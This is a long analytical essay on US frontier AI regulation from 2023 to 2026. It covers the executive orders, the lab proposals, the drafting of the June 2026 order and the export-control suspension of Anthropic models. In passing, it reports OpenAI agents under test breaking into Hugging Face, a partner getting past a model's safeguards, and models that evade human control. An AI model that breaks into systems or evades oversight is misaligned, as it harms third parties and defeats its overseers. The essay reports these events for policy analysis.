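Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, make a careful argument for relying on industry. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are at an early stage, and that developers are best placed to improve them, while regulators have limited expertise and access to information. A law that specifies a testing protocol in detail may therefore be out of date within a year, and companies will keep complying with it anyway. So they would begin with broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure, and let developers work out how to meet them. Regulators would judge whether the result is good enough, since judging a company's method is easier than designing one.

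They also assume that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest. They therefore want regulators and outside parties to monitor compliance closely, and governments to build expertise urgently so that rules can become more specific later. If governments never build that expertise, developers will decide what "safe and secure" means.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would shift more oversight from government to private bodies, which the state would authorise and oversee. These bodies would certify developers who chose to join. In return, developers would be protected from tort suits (civil claims by injured people) over customers' misuse of their models. If a customer used a certified developer's model to write malware, the victim could sue the customer but generally not the developer. Several bodies would compete on cost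 and technical standards. They would oversee whole companies, because developers now change a model's weights almost weekly and a certificate for one version soon goes out of date.

Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, had made a similar proposal with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) argued that public regulators are too slow and have too little money to keep up with AI. The obvious objection is that certifiers who compete for customers may do so by being lenient. Ball recognises this danger and includes safeguards, but these would work only if the government could recognise a lenient certifier, which takes some of the expertise his scheme is meant to do without.

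The labs make a case of their own for binding rules. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. AI is increasingly speeding up the development of its successors, and in July OpenAI agents under test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps:

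1. Outside evaluators get access like that of employees, a commitment Anthropic made at once and wants governments to impose on its competitors.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where antitrust law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, so far as anyone can verify it.

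He had already called in June for a model's release to be "blocked or reversed" by the government if the model fails to meet high safety standards, Axios reported. His sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes legislation combining risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators with speed limits on self-improving AI.

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the September essay and that Trump rejected a slowdown. The critics looked at who would gain. The American Conservative pointed to METR, the nonprofit that Amodei named as a possible evaluator. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine reports that part of its funding came from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere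 but observes that he wants everyone to adopt the testing that Anthropic already does, which would be a small burden for Anthropic.

Some of what Amodei asks for doesn't fit either accusation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states are free to exceed in most areas, and that compliance should not protect a company from being sued. Sacks had accused the labs of wanting an approval process that would supersede product liability, and Amodei now explicitly opposes that. Karpf had accused him of trusting the industry to regulate itself, but Amodei says nobody should regard self-regulation as a complete solution. These are only statements, though, and Mowshowitz, who supports the plan's aims, finds that the labs have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect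 trade secrets.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which came out on the day of Trump's executive order, proposes milder oversight. Once CAISI has the staff and skill, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a launch, and the developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. Large developers would also hire an independent auditor every year. Congress would set a deadline for each evaluation, and if CAISI missed it, even because it lacked staff or computers, the company could release the model without penalty. Federal law would override state laws on the same risks.

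The deadline would prevent the queue Sacks fears, but it would also make the quality of oversight depend on CAISI's budget. If a proper evaluation took six weeks and the law allowed four, every model could legally be released half-tested. OpenAI does ask Congress to fund CAISI properly first. Even so, the Institute for Security and Technology's markup of the paper, also called *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), finds that OpenAI specifies the override of state laws far more fully than the thresholds, measurements and assessors that the rest of the proposal depends on. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* predicts that mandatory reviews will favour large, well-funded companies and perhaps shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market.

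If officials rely on industry mainly because it has the expertise, developers should supply much of the technical content of a threshold, and officials should revise it as models change. Testing should last as long as the tests require. Specialists from outside the labs should do much of the testing, under an agency that is building its own expertise. Companies with poor safety practices should face real penalties, because on this view their incentives can't be trusted.

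### A review in the hands of officials

The Decoder also doubts that the federal review is really voluntary, since the Pentagon has already pressured Anthropic in a separate dispute. Pre-release review adds to the pressure a government can already apply through contracts and export controls. Officials learn about a product before its customers do, and they can delay it by asking for another test, without refusing anything. A month of extra questions may be enough to punish a company with a four-month lead, and the company would struggle to prove that the questions were unnecessary.

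In his paper, Ball raises a more general version of this worry, objecting to a single central regulator for reasons of political economy as well as practicality. If there are several certifiers, a company that has a dispute with one can go to another. Sacks also complained that the proposed standards body would report to the government, and he called the claim that it would be self-regulating a "fig leaf".

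Having no review would not remove the danger, however, because contracts and export controls would remain. A statute with published criteria and a right of appeal might reduce it. Anthropic's draft bill, for example, would let only a judge halt a model, and only for severe, near-term harm. The opposite problem is that any company whose model does badly can say that officials dislike the company, and if the tests are classified, outsiders can't tell whether that is true.

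If this account is correct, we should see vague or secret thresholds, which let officials decide case by case, and testers who answer to the White House or the security agencies. We should also see companies with similar models wait different lengths of time, and companies that have quarrelled with the administration punished through powers unrelated to the review.

### Telling the accounts apart

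Entry-barrier capture and corrosive capture can happen together, even in a single rule. If no company ever failed the $10 million audit in the earlier example, the public would get no protection, yet the start-up would still spend 20% of its revenue. The same could happen if a federal law replaced strict state rules with lengthy paperwork. The two accounts may also be true of different companies, or of one company at different times.

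The barrier-to-entry and weak-oversight accounts conflict over sanctions on the leading labs. A company that wants a barrier to entry can accept a regulator with power to block releases if it expects its own models to pass, while one that wants weak oversight will resist giving anyone that power. In their stated positions, Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about whether a regulator should have that power.

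Weak rules do not prove corrosive capture either, because a company that feared arbitrary government decisions would also want a review to be short, narrow and voluntary. Such a company would seek protections like published criteria and access to a court. A company that feared the test results would care more about keeping them private and free of consequences.

| | Rules keep rivals out | Industry hollows out oversight | Oversight needs industry's knowledge | Officials use review as a weapon |
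|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Reach challengers and open-weight models | High, narrow or unpublished | Developers supply the content; officials revise it as models change | Vague or secret, so officials can decide case by case |
| Testers | A few approved bodies close to the leading labs | Bodies that the labs choose or can turn away | Outside specialists under an agency whose skills grow | Agencies that answer to the White House |
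| Duration | Long, with a queue | Short; release goes ahead when time runs out | As long as the tests need | Unequal for companies with similar models |
| Sanctions | Strict, including power to block release | None, or only embarrassment; federal law overrides stricter state rules | Real penalties for poor safety practice | Pressure through contracts or export controls on companies out of favour |
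| Evidence against | Small and open-weight developers are exempt, and the exemption works | A leading lab has to delay or change a model against its will | The agency's skills don't grow, and company drafts pass unchanged | Officials publish criteria and apply them alike to friends and critics |

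## What federal rules required under Biden and under Trump

Each of the four accounts makes predictions about thresholds, testers, time limits and sanctions that can be checked against the federal texts issued since 2023. Biden's 2023 order required companies to give the government information, but it did not ask for the models themselves. Trump's 2026 order asks companies to hand over their models voluntarily. Neither order gives any official the power to stop a release. These texts don't fit the usual picture of a strict Democratic regime and a lax Republican one.

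### The 2023 commitments and the duty to report

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted eight voluntary commitments, published in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, called the deal "a bridge to where we need to go". The companies promised to test for misuse, harms to society, and national security dangers such as biological and cyber attacks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). Most of them already tested their own models by attacking them. According to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, the new element was that all seven agreed to let outside experts test their systems before releasing them to the public.

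The commitments covered fewer models than the announcement suggested. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, noted that an accompanying document limited the commitments to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" (CNAS 2023). They therefore did not cover chatbots already on sale in July 2023, or new models that only equalled the best one on the market. Companies that broke their commitments faced no stated penalty.

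Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, went further, but most of it applied only to agencies. A president can give orders to his own departments, but he needs a statute to impose a duty on a private company. Under the official text (Federal Register, 2023), NIST had 270 days to write guidelines that would help developers red-team their models. The Energy Department had to build tools for judging whether a model could help with nuclear, biological or chemical threats, and the Commerce Department had to consult the public about open-weight models. None of these provisions required companies to change their practices.

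Section 4.2 was different because it relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that gives the government powers over private industry for national defence. It told the Commerce Department to require reports, within 90 days, from any company that was developing a "potential dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to. The reports had to cover:

- training runs, current and planned, and how the company protected them from sophisticated attackers;
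- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they were guarded;
- the model's results in red-team tests, and what the company had done to reduce the risks.

Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster also had to report where it was and how powerful it was.

Section 3 of the White House's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined dual-use foundation models as large general models that were good, or could easily be made good, at dangerous tasks such as helping amateurs build weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks or evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards. Until the Commerce Department could set better technical conditions, the order used a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such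 as DNA.

The duty covered computing clusters with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days and 10^23 in about 17 minutes. The threshold for biology models was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the usual one, presumably because a small model with detailed knowledge of viruses can be more worrying than a much larger general model.

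Until NIST finished its testing guidance, Biden's Executive Order 14110 required a company to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on biological weapons, software exploits, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication, but did not require it to run those tests. A company that had never tested for biological risks could truthfully report that it had no results and release its model the next day.

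The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. This provision built on an order Trump signed on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term.

The order's safety sections assign the testing guidance to NIST and don't name the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up within NIST soon afterwards. The institute had no power over companies and had access to major new models only through its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements left out other frontier developers. Under Biden, then, the law required companies to report the results of their own tests, but the government could test major new models itself only by agreement with the developer.

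### Revocation and a new name

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, which ended the instruction to collect reports. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It required officials to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy. It also commissioned an AI Action Plan, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The new order did not replace the old reporting duty with any reporting or testing duty of its own.

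In May 2025 the Commerce Department said it would also rescind Biden's "AI diffusion" rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The rule had briefly added AI model weights to the government's list of export-controlled goods and technology.

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the "pro-innovation, pro-science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (*Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said in remarks quoted by CIO Dive, though the institute had never had the power to limit anyone. CAISI stayed inside NIST and became industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing, according to NIST (2025).

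The institute's list of risks did change. *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (Broadband Breakfast, 2025) reports that the renamed body was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to look for foreign influence in the AI systems of America's adversaries. "Such as" allows for other risks, but a danger that nobody has yet seen is hard to demonstrate, and in 2025 a model evading its operators' control was still mostly a danger of that kind.

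The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. The White House's 2026 fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, highlights the plan's call to remove "onerous regulations". The plan also recommended that CAISI evaluate frontier systems for national security risks in partnership with their developers, assess the security of adversaries' models, and publish guidance to help federal agencies test the AI they use. It further recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risk. These recommendations were directed at agencies and did not require companies to do anything.

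The plan makes the 2026 order look less like a change of policy. Ropes & Gray calls the order the administration's "first direct engagement" with testing frontier models before deployment. That overstates the change, because CAISI had signed three new testing agreements a month earlier and the administration had endorsed such work the summer before. In December 2025, Trump also signed an order that sought to displace state AI laws (White House, 2025).

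### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Most of the order of June 2, 2026 is about defending government computers. Section 3, little more than a page in the Federal Register, deals with frontier models. It gives the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to produce a benchmark and a framework, after consulting several White House officials and NIST, which had been the lead agency for testing guidance under Biden.

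Section 3(a) covers the classified cyber benchmark and the threshold for covered frontier models. The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Read literally, that phrase may refer only to setting the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) and Ropes & Gray both take it to include deciding whether each model meets the threshold. If they are right, one official sets the standard and applies it, and nobody outside is in a position to catch an error. The Federation proposes federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors because they already do classified work and don't depend on developers for funding.

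There is a decent argument for classifying the benchmark. Merve Hickok's otherwise critical *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) accepts that secrecy keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. But it adds that a developer's own engineers may not learn the standard unless they hold a security clearance, and that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress. Agencies usually publish a proposed standard and invite comments, and a classified one skips that step. This spares officials the excessive public comments that Wagner described, but it also prevents outsiders from contradicting the companies, which still take part in the process.

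Section 3(b) of Trump's order tells the agencies to design the framework "with AI developers" and names no one else. When Biden's order directed the Energy Department to build its testing tools, it told the department to consult private AI laboratories, academia, civil society and third-party evaluators. Critics say that the industry helped write its own review, and the text of Trump's order did give developers a formal role.

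The framework gives developers options by describing three things they "would be able to" do, whereas Biden's order used mandatory language, saying what the Commerce Department "shall require."

1. They may ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model.
2. They may give the government access to a covered model "for a period of up to 30 days" before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners".
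3. They may work with the government to choose those partners.

Under the second option, the government gets a model at most 30 days before other trusted partners do. If those partners are due to get it on October 1, a company could give it to the government on September 1 or September 29 and comply with the wording either way. The order sets no interval between the date partners get the model and its public release. The word "other" means that the government is itself the first trusted partner. If a company releases a model to the public without giving it to partners first, the clause provides no date from which to count back.

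Access is also "subject to appropriate" terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Developers have real secrets to protect, but the order doesn't specify whether officials may publish what they find or warn the public if a company releases a model that did badly. That depends on what the agencies and developers consider "appropriate".

The order also doesn't say who can be a trusted partner, beyond its aim of protecting critical infrastructure. Early access to the best hacking model would be valuable to a security firm, and a bank that had it could fix flaws before its competitors heard about them. Government officials will help choose the partners, although the White House fact sheet says the administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers". Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose company was by then limiting a launch to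 vetted partners after talks with officials, said he didn't like the idea of the government choosing customers, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Section 3(c) is the promise industry had most reason to want. It provides that nothing "in this section" authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That limit applies only to section 3. Under section 5, the order doesn't impair any authority the law already gives a department, so an agency with a licensing power from another source keeps it.

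### A licence by letter

The Commerce Department used a power of that kind ten days later, when it forced the two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market. On June 12 it ordered the company to stop every foreign national, including those it employed, from using them. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

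The government didn't publish the order or its legal basis. Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the department most likely sent an "is informed" letter under the export control rules. Such a letter tells one company that it needs a licence, takes effect at once and involves no public comment. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had used export controls to cut off access to an AI model before. Rozenshtein finds the theory plausible but not secure, because a model's weights never leave the company's servers when customers use it over the internet, and the rules have not traditionally treated remote use of software as an export. The House had passed a bill in January to change that, which suggests many members thought existing law didn't cover remote use.

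David Sacks said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had got past Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic refused when the government asked it to fix the fault or withdraw the model. But Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow trick, which exposed a few minor flaws that other companies' models could also find. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models of similar ability. That fits the prediction that officials would punish a company they had quarrelled with, since the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic. It would also fit Sacks's account, in which only Anthropic had refused.

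The department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic added a safeguard against the trick. According to the Hindustan Times' *Why the US restricted & then restored Anthropic's most powerful AI models*, Lutnick recorded in his letter the company's promise to work with the government on protocols for future models, and reserved the right to bring back a licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments. The promise not to license models was accurate about section 3 but did not protect Anthropic, and a company reading the order today should give section 5 as much weight as section 3(c).

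### The texts side by side

| | 2023 commitments | Executive Order 14110 (Biden) | Executive Order 14409, section 3 (Trump) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Seven companies that signed | Companies developing, or intending to develop, potential dual-use foundation models; owners of very large clusters | Developers that choose to take part |
| Trigger | A model more powerful than the industry frontier of the time | Training compute above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | A cyber score above a threshold set by the NSA director |
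| Risks tested | Misuse, harms to society, national security | Biological weapons, software exploits, influence over events, self-replication | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| Tester | The company and outside experts | The company, which reports its results to the government | Federal agencies |
| Duration | None stated; testing comes before release | Continuing reports, with no wait before release | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
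| Secrecy | Public promises | Public thresholds; reports go to the government | Classified benchmark; nondisclosure terms |
| Consequence of refusal | None stated | Breach of a legal duty once the Commerce Department requires reports; no power to stop a release | None in the order; export controls and other powers remain |

Several parts of federal AI policy carried over from Biden to Trump. NIST still houses the civilian testers, and the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic remained in place because they had never depended on Biden's order. Both presidents worried about models that find software flaws, and both wanted the government to use them for defence. Biden's order had the Defense and Homeland Security departments run pilot projects in which AI found and fixed flaws in government software. Trump's order sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, that does similar work with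 private companies. Trump's order provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury did not specifically request any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

The Trump administration ended Biden's mandatory reporting, along with the compute threshold, the reports on computing clusters and the questions about how well companies guard their model weights. Dropping the questions about weights is strange for a government focused on security. The Congressional Research Service describes the wider change as a shift from AI safety to AI security, meaning from how a model behaves to the threats that outsiders pose. Biden's definition included models that evade human control, and his reporting duty covered self-replication, but Section 3 mentions neither. That omission looks worse since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A benchmark of hacking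 skill would probably flag a model capable of such a break-in, but it isn't designed to show whether the model would carry one out unprompted.

Three things are new: an intelligence agency is in charge of the threshold, the definition of who is covered is secret, and a presidential order asks for early access to the models and gives the government a part in choosing their first users. The government is also a customer. Three days after the order, a national security memorandum told the security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced frontier models "broadly available" to their staff, which gives the agencies a reason to want good relations with the developers whose products they examine. The September accord added promises about outside auditors but didn't create a legal duty. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that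 by December the accord also had some dates for keeping those promises.

As written, section 3 best fits the explanation that industry weakens oversight, because its threshold is narrow and unpublished, its review is short and it carries no sanction. Its vague criteria and security-agency testers are also what one would expect if officials wanted to use oversight as a weapon. It fits least well with the explanation that established firms shut out rivals, because small developers can choose not to take part.

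### Motives and compliance

A clause's wording can show whom it suits but not who asked for it. A secret threshold would suit a company that wanted few models covered, but also an official who wanted to decide case by case or an NSA analyst concerned only with foreign hackers. The same is true of the review's length. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes a reported cut from 90 days in earlier drafts to 30 in the final order as a compromise between factions inside the administration. The signed order contains only the number 30, so it can't show whether companies pressed for the cut or officials who dislike regulation chose it on their own. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture depends on which of these happened.

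*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that scores policy texts on how much they emphasise safety, national security, civil rights, antitrust and industrial policy. The tool can help legislators compare hundreds of bills, and Biden's and Trump's orders would very likely score differently on it. But Carvão, Adler and colleagues state that it measures emphasis and does not assess whether a policy works. A strongly worded duty that no company obeys could score higher on safety than a mild request that every company follows.

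The published texts also reveal little about compliance. The 2023 commitments came with no public count of the tests companies ran or the promises they kept. Companies sent their reports under Biden's order to the government, so outsiders couldn't see who had filed or what they had left out. Under Trump, the White House withheld the detailed framework, the most important document, and wouldn't say when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

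CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on August 3 that the White House would meet industry partners the next day to discuss the framework. By September, a coalition of groups from left and right was asking for the framework to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the companies that had read the rules were the big ones, while open-source developers had largely missed the preview. A small developer can still stay out of the review, but if it joins, it will be reviewed under rules that its largest competitors have already read.

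## How the June 2026 executive order was drafted

Politico published a draft of Executive Order 14409 eleven days before Trump signed the final version. Comparing the changes between the two with what companies were reportedly asking for gives a rough test of whether industry pressure altered the order or merely coincided with the changes.

### The model that started it

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a program's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and shared it with selected companies through Project Glasswing so that they could fix their software first.

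Earlier warnings about AI had mostly concerned abilities no model yet had, but Mythos was finding holes in software that banks and government offices were already running. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting of financial executives, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026) describes a call that month between Vice President JD Vance and the heads of the largest AI companies. Vance, who had mocked "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris fourteen months earlier, feared that small-town banks, hospitals and water plants would be attacked and that local governments couldn't cope.

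The Pentagon had recently blacklisted Anthropic, but on April 17 Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that both sides tried to keep the Pentagon dispute out of the meeting, and that the Treasury and other agencies hoped to get access to Mythos themselves.

The White House then asked Anthropic not to give the model to more companies. Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that the White House didn't apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.5 was almost as capable in tests by OpenAI and UK AISI. He described the handling of Anthropic as an ad hoc licensing process for a single model. Officials were already influencing who could use a frontier model before anyone had drafted an order, without any published rules.

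David Sacks, who stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March but still advised him, accepted that the concerns about Mythos were legitimate. But he said on his podcast that "AI ideologues or doomers" were using it to build a permanent apparatus in Washington, according to The Straits Times' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. He thought requiring government approval before release would solve a problem that didn't exist, because Anthropic and others were already holding such models back. That was a fair description of April 2026, but voluntary restraint gives no protection against a developer that decides to release such a model.

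### From "an FDA drug" to a voluntary draft

In the last week of April, White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for an order. One option was a formal government review, which a working group of officials and tech executives would design. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the labs were cooperating, partly to avoid "more draconian steps". Their later support for the draft is therefore hard to interpret, since a company that expects some kind of rule has good reason to back a mild one.

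Kevin Hassett, who directs the president's National Economic Council, described a much stricter version of the order on May 6. He said companies should release new models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Wiles wrote on X the same day that the White House would empower "America's great innovators, not bureaucracy".

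Kahn wrote that the agencies were also competing for control, with the Commerce Department wanting CAISI to keep its lead in testing models and the intelligence agencies wanting the job for themselves. According to *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026), Bessent privately complained that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was moving too slowly.

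The resulting draft was seven pages long. *Trump's unsigned AI executive order* (Cai, 2026) reported that developers could submit their most advanced models for federal review up to 90 days before release, and that the draft expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The NSA would set a classified threshold for which models the draft covered. The Washington Times (2026) noted that the government's 90 days would come before release to the developer's partners as well as to the public.

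The Washington Post's account, reprinted as *Silicon override* (2026), says officials developed this draft over several weeks, with "extensive input from tech industry leaders". Some of Trump's other supporters wanted far more oversight. That week Steve Bannon, his former strategist, and more than 60 others signed an open letter urging him to test and approve powerful models before release.

### What the companies wanted

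The industry was divided. OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated that they favoured the voluntary system. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, told reporters that the company wanted to innovate "in concert with the government", as Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026) reported in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*. Other industry officials, unnamed in the article, asked the White House to cut the 90 days to 14. Some industry leaders opposed the order altogether.

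The length of the review period affected the government's workload as well as the companies' release dates. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which generally opposes intervention in business, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. If each had spent the full 90 days under review, the government would have been reviewing about six at any time. A 30-day window would reduce that to two, and a 14-day window to about one.

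One of Cai and colleagues' sources said that industry officials also wanted the intelligence agencies to lead the review. By Tuesday, May 19, a summary that the White House shared with companies gave the NSA the final say on which models were covered. If the source is right, industry had got something it wanted two days before the cancellation. But the intelligence agencies had been asking for the same thing, so the result doesn't show which request led to it.

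### The cancelled signing

On Wednesday, May 20, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. Officials thought they had Sacks's support. Three of them had briefed him earlier in the week, and he had said he could live with the order, though he wanted a shorter window. On Wednesday night he began to raise objections. On Thursday morning he called the president "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included, and derailed it", a senior White House official told Cai and colleagues. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before the scheduled start, when some executives were already flying to Washington.

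Sacks argued that companies would in practice need the government's approval, whatever the order called it. According to *Silicon override*, he also said that reviews could delay small updates to existing models. Officials replied that 90 days was a maximum and that minor updates wouldn't have to wait. When he warned that a future administration could abuse the system, they answered that a future president wouldn't be bound by the order anyway. That is true, but having a classified benchmark and trained staff already in place would make it easier for a president to impose compulsory review.

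It is less clear who else spoke to Trump before he decided. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks talked to him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. *Silicon override* credits all three with helping to persuade him, but its more detailed account puts the calls with Musk and Zuckerberg on Thursday afternoon. Musk called the story false, wrote that "the president only spoke to me after declining to sign", and added that he still didn't know what was in the order. Meta said Zuckerberg had also spoken to Trump only afterwards.

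Trump told reporters about the postponement on Thursday morning, so a call that afternoon can't have caused it, though it could have made him less willing to reschedule. Sacks's call is the only call the accounts consistently place before the decision.

Trump said publicly that he was postponing the order because he "didn't like certain aspects" of it and thought it "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China, according to WDEF's *Trump says he's postponing AI executive order*. He didn't say which provisions he meant. The next day he told Burns, Miller and Haslett, "I was hearing concerns, but I was also seeing the concerns myself" (*Trump had 'many' concerns about AI draft policy order*).

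Four people told Cai and colleagues that the delay was partly due to chief executives who couldn't attend at such short notice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all planned to send more junior people. This might explain why the date changed, but not why the review period did.

In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, published in Lawfare, the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) criticised both the decision and the way Trump made it. They accepted that the draft had drawbacks, since a lab that took part would release its models later than one that didn't, and officials who helped choose the trusted partners could favour some firms over others. But they thought the security threat justified these drawbacks, and that the draft was about as modest as federal intervention could be. If even this was too much, they wrote, then voluntary oversight was the most the administration would accept, rather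 than a starting point.

Their other complaint was that the White House had no reliable way to settle such disagreements, so policy depended on whom the president had spoken to last. They warned that cancelling the order would leave officials to get access to models through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case. The warning was sound, but signing the order did not solve the problem. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which did not depend on the order, to force two Anthropic models off the market.

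### Ninety days become thirty

Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross revived the order. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration that it couldn't put off an order forever and that their models were only getting more powerful. Officials worked through the weekend and met on Monday, June 1, with Sacks on the phone. Trump approved the order that night because he felt a 30-day window had enough industry support, and he signed it on Tuesday.

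The lobbying firm BGR (2026) found two notable differences between the May draft and the signed order. The order cut the 90 days to 30, and it required the agencies to consult the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, whereas the draft had named only the director. The second change may matter little. No report suggests that any company asked for it, and it looks more like a result of the Commerce Department's struggle to keep its role.

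| Request | Who reportedly made it | May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| No order | Sacks and some industry leaders | An order, ready to sign | An order |
| A 14-day window | Unnamed industry officials | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Intelligence agencies in charge | Industry officials, and the agencies themselves | NSA decides which models count | Unchanged |
| A ban on mandatory licensing | Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy | Included | Unchanged |
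| Advanced models only | Sacks | Included | Unchanged |
| Mandatory testing | Bannon and other Trump supporters | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The companies that wanted the maximum review period cut from 90 days to 14 got 30, about four-fifths of the reduction they sought. That suggests a bargain, although nobody outside the talks knows whether 14 was a serious request or an opening bid. Neither version set a minimum, so officials could ask for less time. MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026) quotes Sacks as saying that labs could now comply without delaying new models, which implies that he expected officials to ask for the whole window.

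In Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), a source says that Sacks secured a voluntary framework limited to advanced models, in addition to the 30 days, and that he and Baasch pushed for the language against licensing. But Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, points out that the May draft already contained that language and was already voluntary and limited to frontier models. Sacks therefore can't have won these points by stopping the signing, though he may have won them earlier in the spring.

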